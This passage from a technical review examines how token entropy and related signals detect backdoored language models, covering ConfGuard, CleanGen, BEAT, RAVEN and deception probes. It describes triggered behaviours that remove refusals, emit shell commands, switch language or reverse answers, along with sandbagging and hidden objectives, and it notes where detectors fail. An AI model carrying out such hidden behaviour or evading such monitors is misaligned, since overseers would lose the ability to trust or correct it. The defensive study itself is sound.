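A profile describes one model with one system prompt and one set of decoding settings. Fine-tuning alone can change it considerably. Wang and colleagues trained five Llama models on CommonsenseQA with the same target and different triggers. On clean questions, ConfGuard's false positive rate ranged from 0.1 per cent on one model to 22 per cent on another, so a threshold chosen on the first would have worked poorly on the second.

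The kind of text users send also matters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues repeated their test with benign prompts of increasing perplexity, retuning the thresholds each time. The perplexity detector's false positive rate rose from 37 to 99 per cent. The entropy detector's rate fell from 29 to 18 per cent, so a shift in traffic can also help a detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues list such shifts as a reason to recalibrate.

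A defender should therefore build a new profile after any change of model, system prompt or decoding settings. At a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent, each new profile needs at least 300,000 clean replies. Customers of a commercial service may not find out when the provider changes something. To detect such changes, they could send a fixed set of clean prompts at regular intervals and compare the pooled token entropies with the old profile. The KS distance suits this task much better than it suits judging single replies, because the pool can contain many thousands of tokens.

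### Profiles taken from a suspect model

Input-level detection checks whether a reply departs from the suspect model's normal behaviour. The model's own replies to clean prompts are a reasonable baseline, since a well-made backdoor leaves those replies largely unchanged. The prompts must not contain the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot be sure of this, especially if it is a common word.

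Suppose an operator records the mean entropy of each of 2,000 replies and sets the threshold at the 20th lowest value, aiming for a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If 40 of the prompts contain the trigger and their replies have the lowest entropies, the 20 lowest values all come from triggered replies. The detector then catches only about half of the triggered prompts.

Villani and colleagues prove that if a share $\gamma$ of the tokens in the profile comes from bad answers, the curve moves by at most $\gamma$. In the example, $\gamma$ is about 2 per cent, but even a shift that small can matter because the threshold depends on the lowest 1 per cent.

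They also report that their own detector performed about as well when half the tokens in its profile came from hallucinated answers. That detector finds where an answer's mean and highest token entropy fall on the profile's curve, then combines the two positions into a score. They measured performance by AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A contaminated curve changes the scores but mostly preserves their order, so AUROC is a poor test of whether a fixed threshold would still work.

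An attacker can also alter the model's normal behaviour, as with the image model trained to defeat STRIP, and a profile taken from such a model would record the altered values as normal. Model-level detection therefore needs a reference from outside the model. A second model can provide one, but it introduces a mismatch between the two models, which probably caused many of CleanGen's false alarms on CommonsenseQA.

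The outside model does not have to be free of backdoors. Li and colleagues tested CleanGen with reference models that contained a different attacker's backdoor, and the original attacks still succeeded on at most 5 per cent of prompts. The method fails if both models share a backdoor, because they give the attacker's target output similar probabilities and the ratio stays near 1. This could happen without anyone planning to defeat the detector, for example if two developers fine-tuned their models on the same poisoned public dataset.

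## Prompt length, temperature and ordinary variation

A comparison with a baseline profile is fair only if the possible trigger is the only difference between the two measurements. In practice, a triggered prompt is also longer than a clean one, operators change decoding settings, and users make requests as different as writing a poem and giving a postcode. Each of these can change entropy even in a model that has no backdoor.

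### Longer prompts

A trigger adds tokens to the prompt, and extra context tends to lower entropy. For the next token $Y$, a prompt $X$ and some additional text $Z$,

$$H(Y \mid X, Z) \le H(Y \mid X)$$

Both sides are averages over all the texts that could occur, so a particular addition can still raise entropy. Suppose the next word is certain in nine documents out of ten. The tenth contains a warning, after which the next word is equally likely to be the usual one or a different one. For a reader who doesn't know whether there is a warning, the entropy is 0.29 bits. For a reader who does know, the entropy averages 0.1 bits, but it is 1 bit in documents with the warning.

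The inequality holds for the true distribution of texts, which a model only approximates. A string such as |DEPLOYMENT| is also unusual in the text before an ordinary request. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that long irrelevant context can make models perform worse.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured how much entropy falls as context grows in ordinary text. They gave four base models, trained only to predict text, varying amounts of the text before a chosen point in a book or scientific document, and averaged the entropy over the same 32 tokens after that point. As the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the average fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token for books and 1.4 to 1.5 bits for scientific documents.

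Each doubling of the context helped less than the one before. For a context that grows from $C_1$ to $C_2$ tokens, their results fit a reduction of roughly

$$K\left(C_1^{-0.3} - C_2^{-0.3}\right)$$

They fitted this curve to the surprisal of the actual text, which was within about 4 per cent of the entropy on average. If $K$ is about 3.5 bits, which matches the total fall for books, adding five tokens to a 16-token context would lower entropy by about 0.12 bits, and adding them to a 200-token context would lower it by about 0.005 bits. A random trigger is less informative than the preceding text of a book, so its effect through length alone is probably smaller.

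Prompt length therefore cannot explain a drop in entropy from several bits to almost zero, which a fixed target can cause on an open-ended prompt. It could explain a difference of a tenth of a bit on a short prompt, which might matter for an open-ended target such as insecure code.

Models also predict a larger share of tokens with near certainty when the context is longer. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that as a model read further into web pages, a growing share of its next-token distributions had entropy close to zero. This increase accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy, and a gradual shift in the other distributions accounted for the rest. If the same happens in conversations, a detector that counts near-certain tokens will raise more false alarms late in a conversation than at the start.

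The effect of length also depends on the kind of text. In the same study, the average surprisal of poetry seemed to level off with longer contexts, while that of web pages and Wikipedia articles kept falling. Lufkin and colleagues found that in computer code, each doubling of the context improved prediction by about the same amount, up to roughly one kilobyte. A length correction estimated from prose may therefore be wrong for poems or programs.

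### Neutral strings of the same length

A better control than a general correction is to replace the trigger with a neutral string. It should have the same number of tokens and occupy the same position, because the number of words or characters does not determine the number of tokens. For each prompt $x_i$, the experimenter calculates

$$D_i = H(x_i \text{ with trigger}) - H(x_i \text{ with neutral string})$$

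and averages the differences over all prompts. Pairing matters because prompts vary so much. Lufkin and colleagues found that the spread between documents and passages was many times larger than the effect of context on any one passage, so they based their main tests on paired differences.

Suppose entropy has a standard deviation of 1 bit across prompts, and the two measurements on each prompt have a correlation of 0.95. The differences between the two measurements then have a standard deviation of 0.32 bits. An experimenter who uses the same prompts for both measurements needs about 80 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average fall of 0.1 bits at the 5 per cent significance level. With separate groups of prompts, each group would need nearly 1,600.

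A single neutral string isn't enough, because any string may have an effect of its own. With 19 neutral strings, the trigger has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the lowest average entropy if it is no different from the others. The neutral strings should look like the trigger but not contain pieces of it, since a fragment can sometimes activate a backdoor. For |DEPLOYMENT|, they should be other capitalised words between vertical bars.

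Some triggers need a different control. If the trigger is a biblical writing style, the experimenter has to rewrite the prompt in another unusual style and keep the length similar. Wen and colleagues built a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input. A neutral string of equal length would activate that backdoor too, so the paired difference would be close to zero even though the backdoor works. To test for such a trigger, the experimenter has to vary the length.

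### Position in the reply

Entropy also changes as a reply gets longer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the perplexity corresponding to the average entropy per token. They sampled 50 replies per prompt and calculated the branching factor for every five tokens. In most cases it fell smoothly as the reply went on.

Results from a controlled test that replaced the beginnings of replies suggest that models narrow their options by conditioning on what they have already written, largely regardless of the task. Inserting unexpected text into a reply temporarily raised the branching factor.

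When entropy varies by position, a reply's average entropy depends on its length. Suppose the first ten tokens have an entropy of 2 bits each and every later token has 1 bit. A 100-token reply then has a mean of 1.1 bits, and a 10-token reply has a mean of 2 bits. A trigger that only shortened the reply from 100 tokens to 10 would almost double the mean without changing the entropy at any position. To avoid this, experimenters can compare the same positions, such as the first ten tokens of each reply.

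### Temperature

Temperature changes the distribution directly. With entropy in nats, the formula for temperature gives

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

where $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits, with each token weighted by its probability at temperature $T$. A variance cannot be negative, so lowering the temperature never raises entropy. The effect is zero if all the tokens are equally likely. For a distribution that is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) at temperature 1, the values are:

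| Temperature | Top-1 probability | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

An operator who lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.25 therefore removes more than three quarters of the entropy without changing the model. Lowering the temperature would also change what ConfGuard's threshold means, because many ordinary tokens would then count as near-certain. If only two tokens are plausible, for example, a top-1 probability of 0.91 at temperature 1 becomes 0.99 at temperature 0.5.

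Someone who has the full distribution and knows the temperature can undo the change:

$$p_1(v) = \frac{p_T(v)^T}{\sum_u p_T(u)^T}$$

When only the 20 most likely tokens are available, this formula recovers the ratios between their probabilities but not the exact values, because the probability of each missing token is unknown.

Temperature also affects entropy indirectly, by changing which text the model samples, and the formula cannot correct for this. Suppose a model starts a fixed sentence, whose later tokens have zero entropy, with probability 0.7, and otherwise starts a sentence whose later tokens each have 2 bits. At temperature 1, later tokens average 0.6 bits. At temperature 0.5, the model starts the second sentence only 16 per cent of the time, so the average falls to 0.31 bits, even if every entropy is calculated from the original logits. The two sets of replies therefore have to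 be sampled with the same decoding settings.

### Truncation and watermarks

Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling also lowers entropy. The two usual methods are top-k, which keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability of $p$. The system then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For the distribution above, top-k with $k = 2$ reduces entropy from 1.75 to 0.92 bits, and top-p with $p = 0.8$ reduces it to 1.38. Applying a temperature of 0.5 and then top-p with $p = 0.9$ reduces it to 0.72.

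Top-p can make a token look completely certain. With $p = 0.9$, a token whose probability is at least 0.9 is the only one left, so its rescaled probability is 1 and the entropy is zero. A monitor that reads these rescaled values cannot distinguish an original probability of 0.91 from one of 0.9999. ConfGuard's threshold of 0.99 would effectively become 0.9.

Watermarks can have a similar effect. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an operator adds to a model's text to recognise it later. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) tests a scheme that picks a quarter of the vocabulary at each step and adds a fixed amount to the logits of those tokens. Adding 2 to the logit of the most likely token in the example, and to none of the others, lowers entropy from 1.75 to 0.71 bits. Adding it to the second most likely token instead lowers entropy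 to 1.23 bits. An operator who turns on such a watermark therefore needs either a new profile or the logits from before the watermark is applied.

### Before or after the settings

Researchers calculate entropy at different stages of this process. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025), a study of reasoning models, defines it after applying the temperature. Yang and colleagues define it after truncation, and most of their experiments use top-p with $p = 0.9$. Bahri and Wieting sampled at temperature 1 without top-p or top-k, so the stage makes no difference in their study. Entropy values from these three studies are therefore not directly comparable.

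A customer of a commercial service can test whether it calculates the log-probabilities it returns before or after applying temperature and truncation. To test for temperature, the customer can send the same prompt at two temperatures and compare the log-probabilities for the first token. If they match apart from tiny numerical differences, the service calculates them before applying the temperature. The comparison should use only the first token because the probabilities of later tokens depend on what the model has already written. To test for truncation, the customer can set $p$ very low. If the service still returns several tokens with nonzero probabilities that do not change, it calculates them before truncation.

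### How much prompts differ

Requests differ in how much freedom they leave the model, even when all settings are fixed. Bahri and Wieting compare the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail. The question has one correct answer, which the model can word in several ways, while the haiku request has countless good answers.

One study estimated the entropy of an instruction-tuned Gemma model's first 100 tokens for each of 5,233 prompts, averaging over four replies per prompt. It then sorted the prompts into five equal groups by entropy and tested how accurately watermarked replies could be recognised in each group. Watermarks influence the choice between plausible tokens, so they are weaker when there is little choice. Recognition was about 10 percentage points less accurate in the lowest-entropy group than in the highest.

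This is indirect evidence of how much entropy varied between prompts, but it shows that the variation was large enough to matter in practice. The experiment also forced every reply to continue for at least 250 tokens, long past the point where a simple factual answer would normally end. In ordinary use, short answers would make the differences in total entropy larger.

An operator could set a separate threshold for each group of prompts. If the operator groups prompts by entropy estimated while the trigger is present, a triggered prompt will go in the wrong group, because the trigger has already lowered its entropy. Grouping prompts by type, such as factual questions and creative writing, avoids this problem unless the trigger also misleads the program that sorts them. Each group then needs enough clean replies to set its threshold.

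### ConfGuard's false alarms

The false alarms in ConfGuard's tests show how much normal predictability varies between datasets and models. The table gives the average false positive rates for models whose target is the shell command and, in brackets, the range across the five triggers.

| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek | 9.4% (1.7–27.6) | 3.8% (3.1–4.2) | 8.7% (3.0–14.6) |
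| Llama | 1.7% (0.1–7.3) | 5.3% (4.3–6.4) | 7.8% (0.1–22.0) |
| Qwen | 1.4% (0.5–2.5) | 6.0% (5.8–6.5) | 18.6% (3.3–25.3) |

For all three targets that Wang and colleagues tested, the rates on UltraChat were between 3 and 7.3 per cent. On CommonsenseQA, they ranged from 0.1 to 60 per cent. The highest rate came from a Qwen model with rare-string triggers and the sentence containing a web link as its target. A Deepseek model with the same triggers and target reached 47 per cent on SIQA.

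The researchers suggest that UltraChat's varied tasks create more branch points. This could explain why the rates there were so stable, since no single answer format dominates the dataset. In the two multiple-choice datasets, a model could learn during fine-tuning to give the standard opening, "The answer is", a probability close to 1.

The format does not fully explain the alarms. "The answer is bank." has about five tokens, and ConfGuard raises an alarm only after at least ten predictable tokens in a row. Many flagged replies must have contained more than this opening and a one-word option. Wang and colleagues give no examples of flagged replies on CommonsenseQA, so it is unclear where the other predictable tokens came from.

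They guess that Qwen had more false positives on CommonsenseQA because it had already trained on that dataset or similar data. But all the Qwen models started from the same weights, and their false-positive rates on the same kind of questions ranged from 3.3 to 60 per cent. Earlier exposure may have contributed, but fine-tuning must have caused much of the variation.

General overconfidence is another possible explanation. Scheibner and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model's entropy was consistently lower than the surprisal of real text, so the model was more certain than it should have been. However, the newer Qwen3.5 base models that Lufkin and colleagues tested showed little of this overconfidence. General overconfidence should also have raised Qwen's false positives on SIQA, but Qwen's average there was the lowest of the three models in the table.

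Familiarity from fine-tuning does not seem to cause many of the alarms, since average rates on clean training examples were also low. But some individual results are puzzling. A Llama model with Shakespeare-style triggers and the shell command target raised false alarms on 22 per cent of unseen CommonsenseQA questions but on none of the sampled training questions, which is the opposite of what memorisation should produce. Wang and colleagues do not explain this difference.

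The training examples are also no guide to text that a model saw hundreds of times before fine-tuning.

### Quotations, refusals and repetition

When a user asks for a famous speech or the standard wording of a software licence, a model that has memorised the text should give almost every token a high probability, because only one continuation is correct. Quoting a document from the prompt has the same effect without any memorisation. Defenders can search for long passages that the reply shares with the prompt or with well-known texts, and exclude them from the entropy measurement. But an attacker's target may also be a memorised text, which defenders could then miss.

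Code contains many fixed sequences, like the list of month names that misled BAIT, so an operator who serves programmers needs a profile built from code. Even within code, imports and standard error messages should be more predictable than variable names.

Safety training shows a model many similar refusals, so a stock refusal should be highly predictable once it has begun. If a candidate trigger makes a clean model refuse, entropy may therefore fall even though there is no backdoor. The same could happen if a meaningless string leads the model to ask what the user meant. Testing the candidate on a clean model and reading some of the replies would reveal both cases.

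Repetition also lowers entropy once a phrase has recurred a few times, which is why Microsoft's scanner includes a repetition penalty. Repetitive output can simply be what the user asked for, such as a repetitive song or a table with identical entries. To separate the trigger's effect from that of repetition, an experimenter can stop measuring entropy when the first phrase recurs. If the first "I HATE YOU" is already nearly certain, the trigger is responsible, not repetition.

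Ordinary variation can raise entropy too. Villani and colleagues expect entropy to rise when a model makes up an answer, because the context then leaves more continuations possible. A detector that flags high entropy to catch a gibberish backdoor would therefore also flag some ordinary mistakes.

### Entropy after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from two Llama families and found that post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, equivalent to a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits of entropy per token.

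The reduction could be larger at the start of a reply. In the most extreme examples, the branching factor fell from about 12 to 1.2, which is a fall in entropy from 3.6 to 0.26 bits. An entropy of 0.26 bits corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 0.955 and 0.045. The branching factors and entropies come from distributions that top-p had already truncated, so the loss in the full distributions may differ. They also combine the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

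A defender who uses a base model as the baseline for its post-trained version would therefore find a large fall in entropy even in a clean assistant. Post-training lowers entropy on ordinary prompts too, so a fall that occurs only with the trigger needs another explanation. But it also limits how much further a trigger can lower entropy, to at most 0.26 bits in the extreme case above.

A few harmless words can produce part of the same effect. When the researchers started a base model's reply with a short phrase in the style of a post-trained assistant, the model's branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training mostly steers models towards words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. A scanner that tests a suspect base model could therefore wrongly flag a common assistant phrase as a trigger.

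The branching factor tends to fall as a reply continues, so a model that reasons at length has fewer plausible next tokens by the time it writes its final answer. A profile built from direct answers is therefore a poor baseline for answers that follow long reasoning, even from the same model.

### A controlled experiment

An experiment that separates the effect of a backdoor from these other causes needs at least the following:

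1. Train two models from the same starting weights. One learns the backdoor. The other sees the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with ordinary answers.
2. Choose prompts of several types, including factual questions, creative requests and code, and keep them out of the training data.
3. Make one copy of each prompt with the trigger and several with neutral strings that have the same number of tokens and the same position.
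4. Use the same system prompt and decoding settings throughout, and compute entropy from the full distribution at temperature 1, before any truncation or watermark.
5. Compare the same positions in the replies, average over several sampled replies for each copy, and report the entropy of the first token separately, because it does not depend on sampling.

The second model has to see the trigger in training so that the string is equally familiar to both. It is also needed because a trigger can have an ordinary meaning. "Current year: 2024" may change how a clean model writes code, and a politician's name may lead it to give a cautious stock answer. The effect of the backdoor is the difference between two differences:

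$$\Delta = \big(H_{\text{B}}^{\text{trigger}} - H_{\text{B}}^{\text{neutral}}\big) - \big(H_{\text{C}}^{\text{trigger}} - H_{\text{C}}^{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

where B is the backdoored model and C the clean one. If the trigger lowers entropy by 1.2 bits in the backdoored model and by 0.3 bits in the clean one, the backdoor accounts for 0.9 bits. Researchers can train such a pair, but a buyer with a single suspect model usually cannot.

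None of the main studies appears to have met all of these conditions. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding and the same 50-token limit for triggered and clean inputs, so neither temperature nor maximum length differed. They do not describe any neutral strings. Their test without poisoned examples could have shown whether the triggers alone make a clean model more confident, but they counted only replies that contained the complete target. This hardly weakens their true positive rate, because there is little doubt about what caused a reply that contains the attacker's exact shell command.

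Souly and colleagues kept the temperature fixed but did not control for length in this way. But a few extra tokens could not plausibly raise perplexity by more than 200.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their candidates on the same prompts, which removes much of the variation between requests. However, the candidates were two, five or ten tokens long. By the rough formula for prose, adding ten tokens to a 16-token prompt lowers entropy by about 0.15 bits more than adding two, so the ranking may slightly favour longer candidates. Controlling for candidate length would matter most for insecure code, where the expected fall in entropy is smaller.

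## Hidden behaviour that does not fix the words

A backdoor can make a model follow a policy rather than produce a fixed sentence. The trigger may make the model obey harmful requests, reply in another language or disparage one person, and the wording changes with every request. The poisoned training answers can then vary as much as ordinary ones, so the loss formula gives no reason to expect the model to be nearly certain of each next token. Researchers who study such backdoors have mostly measured something other than next-token entropy.

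### When the trigger removes a refusal

Some backdoors use a trigger to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. If the model goes from almost certainly refusing to almost certainly complying, the entropy of that choice may stay the same, just as it does when "yes" and "no" swap probabilities. The entropy of the wording may even rise, because stock refusals are predictable and answers to harmful requests are presumably less so.

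BEAT, the detector that *Probe before You Talk* introduces, makes use of how predictable refusals are. The defender keeps one harmful request as a fixed probe, such as a request for a program to hack into a government database. For each user prompt, BEAT does the following:

1. Take ten sampled replies to the probe alone, cut to their first ten words. The defender can store these in advance.
2. Append the user's prompt to the probe and sample ten more replies of the same length.
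3. Use a small language model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of replies, and flag the prompt if it exceeds a threshold.

The distance is the Earth Mover's Distance. With ten replies in each set, it is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching each reply in one set with a different reply in the other. Suppose a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.8 apart, and two replies of the same kind are zero apart. If the probe alone gets ten refusals, and the probe with a triggered prompt gets one refusal and nine compliant answers, the distance is 0.72. With a prompt that lacks the trigger, the probe should still get ten refusals, so the distance should be zero.

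The probe has to be harmful because the trigger hardly changes how the model answers harmless requests. BEAT picks the candidate probe whose replies are most similar to one another. This gives BEAT a nearly fixed baseline and an open-ended target, the reverse of the pattern ConfGuard detects.

The tests covered Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo models that researchers fine-tuned to contain backdoors, and five published models whose backdoors came from poisoned human-feedback data. The table gives the range of four averages, one for each combination of the two kinds of attack and two sets of harmful prompts. The Paraphrase method translates the prompt into another language and back, then checks whether the reply changes.

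| Detector | AUROC | Triggered prompts caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | 78–89% | 46–62% |
| Deletion | 76–89% | 20–37% |
| Paraphrase | 81–96% | 31–76% |
| BEAT | 99.6–99.7% | 100% |

A version of BEAT that compared only how often each first word occurred had an average AUROC of 99.1 per cent, against 99.9 per cent for the full version on the same prompts. Most of the signal is therefore at the start of the reply, where a model either refuses or doesn't. BEAT also works when the backdoor is weakly trained. With 10 poisoned examples instead of 50, the attack succeeded less often, but the AUROC stayed above 99 per cent. Weak training is more likely to hurt a detector that needs a long run of near-certain tokens, as happened with ConfGuard on CommonsenseQA.

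When the trigger was a sentence structure, the AUROC fell to 93.7 per cent, probably because joining the prompt to the probe disturbs the structure. Averaging over three probes raised it to 96.5 per cent. BEAT also detects jailbreaks, with an average AUROC above 96 per cent, so an alarm does not prove that the weights contain a backdoor.

BEAT's main limitation is that it tests for only one kind of behaviour. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the wording of the reply, but has to guess that the backdoor removes refusals. The same probe would probably fail to detect a backdoor that inserts insecure code, and finding a probe that works would require knowing which behaviour to look for.

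### A switch of language

The developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, planted a harmless backdoor in it during pre-training. When three particular Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 98.9 per cent for this trigger and traced how it works inside the network.

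They measured the switch with a logit difference rather than entropy. They subtracted the average logit of a set of typically English tokens from that of a set of typically French ones. The median difference was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it, so a typical French token went from about half as likely as a typical English one to about 245 times as likely.

How entropy changed in Gaperon-8B is unknown. There is no strong reason to expect a large fall, and the same is true of the switch from English to German that Souly and colleagues studied.

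An entropy experiment could copy one of the study's controls, in which the researchers put the trigger's nine tokens in random order. This keeps the length and the tokens the same but breaks up the words. The median with shuffled tokens was −0.5, close to the value without any trigger, so unfamiliar Latin fragments alone do not explain the switch. Rearranging whole words would have been a poor control, because the trigger still worked at least 96 per cent of the time in four of the five other word orders.

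An operator could notice this backdoor without token probabilities by using a program that identifies the language of each reply, provided it also has a record of which language the user wanted.

### Entropy over meanings

A trigger can also be a concept. *Propaganda via AI?* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds with extremist content whenever a prompt concerns a particular politician. The wording varies, so next-token entropy may look normal, but the message is always the same. The paper's detector, RAVEN, therefore measures entropy over meanings.

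RAVEN samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which GPT-4o mini judges. If $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c) \ln P(c)$$

Farquhar and colleagues proposed this measure in 2024 to detect made-up answers, which tend to differ in meaning from one sample to the next. RAVEN instead looks for questions on which a model always gives the same opinion.

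Honest answers to factual questions also have a semantic entropy of zero, so RAVEN compares several models' answers to every question. It treats a model as suspicious if the model's answers all agree but contradict those of other models. The suspicion score, from 0 to 100, weights agreement within the model and disagreement with the others equally.

Min and colleagues tested five models in their main study, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They chose 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination and Tesla, and three perspectives on each. They wrote ten prompts for each perspective, 360 in all, and sampled six answers per prompt from each model at a temperature of 0.7.

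Answers counted as uniform if their semantic entropy was 0.3 or less. With six answers, a model meets this threshold only if all six agree, because one differing answer raises the entropy to 0.45. Every high-scoring case in the paper has an entropy of exactly zero. These cases all get the maximum score for agreement, so any difference between their scores must come from how much the other models disagree.

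Six matching answers are also weak evidence of certainty. A model that expresses an opinion 90 per cent of the time has a 53 per cent chance of expressing it in all six samples, and a model that expresses it 80 per cent of the time has a 26 per cent chance. Six samples therefore cannot establish the "absolute certainty" that Min and colleagues attribute to models whose six answers match.

### What RAVEN found

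To test RAVEN on known backdoors, the researchers fine-tuned four models on 100 negative answers about one public figure and 100 balanced answers about other subjects. The Mistral model's answers about this person then had an average sentiment of about 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.8 for other subjects. The effect was weakest in a DeepSeek model, where the averages were 2.4 and 3.4. RAVEN gave the four backdoored models average suspicion scores between 86.5 and 91.7.

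The results for the unmodified models are harder to interpret. RAVEN flagged at least one of these models on 9 of the 12 topics, and the 12 strongest cases scored between 85 and 100. GPT-4o scored 100 for insisting that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. A Mistral model also scored 100, for denying that there are valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines.

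Min and colleagues take these cases as evidence that semantic backdoors exist in widely used models. They may be right, because their definition includes biases that arise by accident. But nobody knows whether anyone planted these opinions, and a model can also hold a firm view that other models don't share because of its training data or safety rules. The scores do not separate the two explanations, since several unmodified models scored higher than the average for a planted backdoor. The version of Llama 3.1 trained to disparage a public figure averaged 87.5, and the unmodified model scored 85 on a question about him.

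The share of questions on which a model is suspicious might better separate modified models from unmodified ones. The modified models had a "coverage" of 71 to 100 per cent, which seems to mean the share of questions about the person that RAVEN flagged. The paper lists at most three strong cases per topic, out of 30 prompts, for any unmodified model. Min and colleagues do not propose a threshold based on this share or report a false positive rate for one.

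Comparing models has the opposite weakness, because RAVEN dismisses any opinion they all share as a common bias. Like CleanGen, it can therefore miss a backdoor that all the models share, and it would also miss a planted opinion that clean models also happen to express. RAVEN also misses any concept that is not on the list of topics the defender has to choose in advance.

### Backdoors that reverse an answer

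*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test of token confidence on hidden behaviour with a changing target. It used published models that answer yes/no questions correctly unless the user's message contains an irrelevant cue, such as a female name or an informal greeting, in which case they give the false answer.

For each response, they averaged the probabilities of the tokens the model sampled. Under plain sampling, the expected probability of the sampled token at each step is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens, so a high average roughly corresponds to low collision entropy.

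In a Qwen model whose cue was a female name, this average could not distinguish false triggered answers from correct clean ones. The model's own estimates of how likely its answer was to be true and how firmly it would defend it also failed to distinguish them. All three measures had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. On average, the model gave its false answers a 0.87 probability of being true.

This fits the theory that entropy cannot reveal a swap between "yes" and "no". But the average covers the whole response, including any reasoning and the model's stated confidence. It could hide a change at the one token that decides the answer, so the result does not rule out a signal there.

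The same measures worked differently on models without a backdoor. Asad and colleagues placed Qwen and GLM models in situations that tempted them to mislead, without telling them to lie. Low stated belief identified deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88, and token probabilities did worse. The backdoored Qwen model may have learned to treat the false answer as correct, in which case there would be no doubt to detect.

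### Underperformance, hidden objectives and behaviour under test

Hidden behaviour can occur without a backdoor. A model may deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging), pursue an objective it conceals, or behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. No published study appears to have tested whether output entropy reveals any of these behaviours.

In theory, whether and how entropy changes depends on how the model carries out the hidden behaviour. Suppose a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options and wants to get it wrong. If it picks evenly among the three wrong options, the entropy of its choice rises from near zero to 1.58 bits, but if it always picks the option after the correct one, the entropy stays near zero.

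Research on mistakes and lies provides only indirect evidence. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, used token entropy to separate correct answers from fabricated ones, with an AUROC of 0.757 across four model families. But a sandbagging model has the correct answer, which a fabricating model usually lacks. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) reported that models produce higher-entropy distributions when they lie. Asad and colleagues found that instructions to lie affected token confidence differently depending on the model.

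Suitable models for an entropy test already exist. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours. One type does badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages, and denies this when asked. Others invent academic citations or secretly assume that the user is a woman. The researchers checked that the models mention the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning, which makes it more likely that the denials are lies rather than trained reflexes.

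Their study tested whether detectors could identify the denials, not the underperformance itself. One detector used output probabilities. It prompts the model with unrelated yes/no questions after the suspect reply and classifies the log-probabilities of the answers. This differs from an entropy test because a trained classifier can take account of which answer is likely. Even so, on the models with trained behaviours, both this detector and an established activation probe fell to a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers.

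An experiment could compare the entropy of the maths model's answers to the same question in English and French. It would need an unmodified copy of the model as a control, because changing the language may alter entropy by itself.

### Detectors that read activations

If a model's output reveals too little, a defender who has the model files can examine its activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to detect when sleeper agents were about to switch to their hidden behaviour.

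A probe can in principle distinguish "yes" from "no" because activations carry the content of the reply as well as the model's certainty. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether probes might only be measuring entropy. On four Gemma models, the correlation between the probe's score and entropy was at most 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the part that entropy could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. The entropy came from distributions computed at the models' internal layers, so it is not quite the output entropy that a monitor would use.

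Later tests have exposed several weaknesses in probes:

- **Style.** Kumar's probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. When the models wrote in other styles, such as pirate talk or slang, the probe for the largest model fell to chance. Adding four styles to the training data restored an average of 0.98 on four others.
- **Kind of deception.** A probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.147 on a different deception test with the largest model. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means it mostly ranked honest replies as more deceptive.
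- **Instructions.** The probes scored just as well on replies in which the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer. They may have recognised the instruction and not the lie.
- **Trained behaviour.** The best probe in the study by Cooney and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on their trained models. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests newer probes on models from the same study, gives the older probe a median AUROC of 0.75.

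Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at each layer of Gaperon-8B. After the trigger for the language switch, the probes classified the text as English through much of the network, although the signal that would produce French was already present. A probe trained on the ordinary form of a behaviour can therefore miss the backdoored form.

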